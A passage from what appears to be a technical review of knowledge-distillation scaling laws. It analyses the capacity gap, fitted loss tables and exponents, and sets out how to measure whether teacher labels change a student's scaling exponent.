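The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through L_T. The factor F compares L_T with L_true, the loss the student would have if it trained on real text with the same N and D. F is close to 1 when L_T is much lower than L_true, and falls as L_true approaches L_T. The power of L_T in front makes better teachers harder to imitate, so a student can do worse with a better teacher. Busbridge and colleagues observed this *capacity gap* in their experiments. It resembles the linear result that the true coefficients are usually not the best labels, although the cause may be different.

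The fitted formulas give the losses below for a student with one billion parameters. A teacher could reach a loss of 2.30 with 1.4 billion parameters and 28 billion training tokens, but would need about 7.75 billion parameters and 155 billion tokens to reach 2.00.

| Student's tokens | Real text | Teacher with loss 2.30 | Teacher with loss 2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 2.49 | 2.41 | 2.32 |
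| 32 billion | 2.33 | 2.34 | 2.25 |
| 128 billion | 2.22 | 2.31 | 2.19 |
| 512 billion | 2.16 | 2.30 | 2.15 |
| Unlimited | 2.08 | 2.30 | 2.09 |

The weaker teacher helps up to about 26 billion tokens. Beyond that, the student would do better on real text. The stronger teacher helps throughout the measured range, but its advantage shrinks from 0.17 to 0.01.

Busbridge and colleagues reach the same conclusion more generally. Distillation beats training on real text when the student's tokens or compute are limited, and the limit grows with the student's size. With ample data, training on real text does at least as well, and distillation matches it only with the best possible teacher for that student. If the teacher would be trained for just one student, using all the compute to train that student directly gives a better model.

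This seems to contradict work in computer vision by Beyer and colleagues (2022), who found that very long distillation works best. Busbridge and colleagues are unsure why, but they point out that the vision experiments repeated a small dataset many times, while their own experiments repeated little text.

### Whether more teacher labels eventually hurt

Zeinalpour and Najafi cite this study as evidence that additional pseudo-labels eventually eliminate a student's advantage over its teacher, even when the student is much more capable. This result appears in an appendix that varies the student's data from 8 to 512 billion tokens. Some students larger than their teachers reached a lower loss than the teacher, but with more tokens their loss rose back towards the teacher's.

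Adding labels makes the student worse than the best student trained on fewer labels, but not worse than its teacher. An interpolating linear student of a noisy teacher can have the same error curve.

Zeinalpour and Najafi add that the language-model study offers no mechanism. The study does explain why the student eventually matches its teacher, since a larger student can represent the teacher's function and will match it after seeing enough of its outputs. It does not explain why the student is better than the teacher for a while before then.

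The evidence comes from the measured curves, not the fitted law. The formula adds a positive amount to L_T, so it cannot describe a student that beats its teacher. Its predicted loss also falls steadily as D grows, so it cannot describe the later rise. Both effects are small enough to fall within the fit's error, which is up to about 1%, or roughly 0.02 at these losses.

### Reading the fitted exponents

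Multiplying the two exponents on the data term gives 0.431 × 0.452 ≈ 0.19 for real text and 0.637 × 0.764 ≈ 0.49 for distillation. For two reasons, it would be wrong to conclude from these products that a teacher's labels more than double the exponent.

First, the term containing D^0.637 has almost no effect. For the billion-parameter student at 8 billion tokens, it is about 0.012, while the size term is 2.9. Nearly all the effect of data comes through F, so 0.637 does not describe how the student's loss falls with more data.

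Second, the two laws subtract different floors from the loss, one using the irreducible loss of 1.22 and the other the teacher's loss. The next table shows how the slopes of the same two curves, on logarithmic axes between 8 and 32 billion tokens, change across three choices of floor. The slopes were calculated before rounding.

| Loss subtracted | Real text | Teacher with loss 2.30 |
|---|---|---|
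| 1.22, the limit for any model | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 2.08, the limit for this student's size on real text | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 2.30, the teacher's loss | 1.39 | 0.72 |

Real text has the steeper slope in every row. The teacher's labels appear steeper only if one compares different rows, such as their 0.72 at the bottom right with the 0.10 or 0.36 for real text on the left.

Busbridge and colleagues say that their law confirms the finding of Ildiz and colleagues that distillation does not improve the scaling law, since under their law distillation brings no improvement when the teacher's loss is fixed. But the fixed teacher weakens this support, because a student of a fixed teacher levels off whatever its exponent would otherwise be, whereas in the theorem the surrogate can improve with every increase in the sample size. The closest comparison would use the best teacher at each amount of data. For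 small amounts of data, the formula gives that teacher a loss of about 1.7, far below the losses of the teachers in the table, so the comparison would depend on extrapolation.

The experiments above support the theory's qualitative picture, in which students filter out some of the teacher's errors and eventually copy the rest, but none of them measures how a scaling exponent changes when teacher labels replace true ones.

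### How to measure the exponent

A proper test needs a teacher that grows with the student's data. One way is to train teachers on a series of true-label sets of size n_t and to set n_s equal to n_t, or to a fixed power of it. The experiment should then measure four errors at each scale:

- the teacher with an ordinary training recipe
- the teacher with the best recipe for that n_t
- the student trained on each teacher's labels
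- the student trained on n_s true labels, and on the teacher's n_t

The last item matters most for pretrained students, because if the student does better when fine-tuned directly on the n_t true labels, the teacher is unnecessary.

Unequal tuning alone could produce an apparent improvement, as a badly chosen teacher penalty does in the theory of Wu and colleagues. In neural networks, weight decay, training time and width could play the same role as the penalty. Training settings that suit small datasets but not large ones would make the teacher's error fall more slowly as data grows, so its student would seem better by comparison. A student exponent better than an ordinary teacher's but not the best-tuned teacher's would match the linear theory. An improvement over both would suggest that pretraining or feature learning adds something the linear models lack.

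To address part of this problem, Busbridge and colleagues used μP, a way of scaling networks that is meant to keep the best learning rate the same as models get wider. They also checked that the same rate worked best for students and for models trained on real text. The choice of validation labels needs similar care. Tuning the student on true labels gives it information that its pseudo-labels lack, and Burns and colleagues found that this can close 10 percentage points of the gap.

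**The range of sizes** has to be wide. Suppose seven dataset sizes are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis and each measured error is accurate to 5%. The standard error of the difference between two exponents is about 0.035 if the sizes span a factor of ten, so a real difference of 0.05 could easily be mistaken for noise. The same difference would be clear if the sizes spanned a factor of a thousand, because the standard error would fall to about 0.012.

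A wrong estimate of **the floor** can make equal exponents look different. For example, suppose two curves both have an exponent of 0.30, and the better labels give 38% less error above the true floor at every size. Over a thousandfold increase in data, the higher curve falls from 1 to 0.126 above that floor. If the estimate of the floor is too high by 0.05, the two slopes appear to be 0.37 and 0.44, so the better labels seem to improve the exponent when they only improve the constant. Both curves should be fitted with the same floor, and the analysis should show how the difference in slopes changes over the plausible range of floors. Artificial tasks with a known floor avoid the problem but are less realistic.

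Crossovers are harder to rule out. An error curve can change slope when label noise starts to dominate, when model size becomes the limiting factor, or when a student has about as many pseudo-labels as its teacher had true labels. A single straight line fitted across the change gives an exponent that matches neither slope. Computing the slope between neighbouring sizes reveals the bend if the errors are measured precisely enough. Another check is to fit only the smaller sizes and then predict the largest, as Busbridge and colleagues did when they tested their law on stronger models than those used to fit it.
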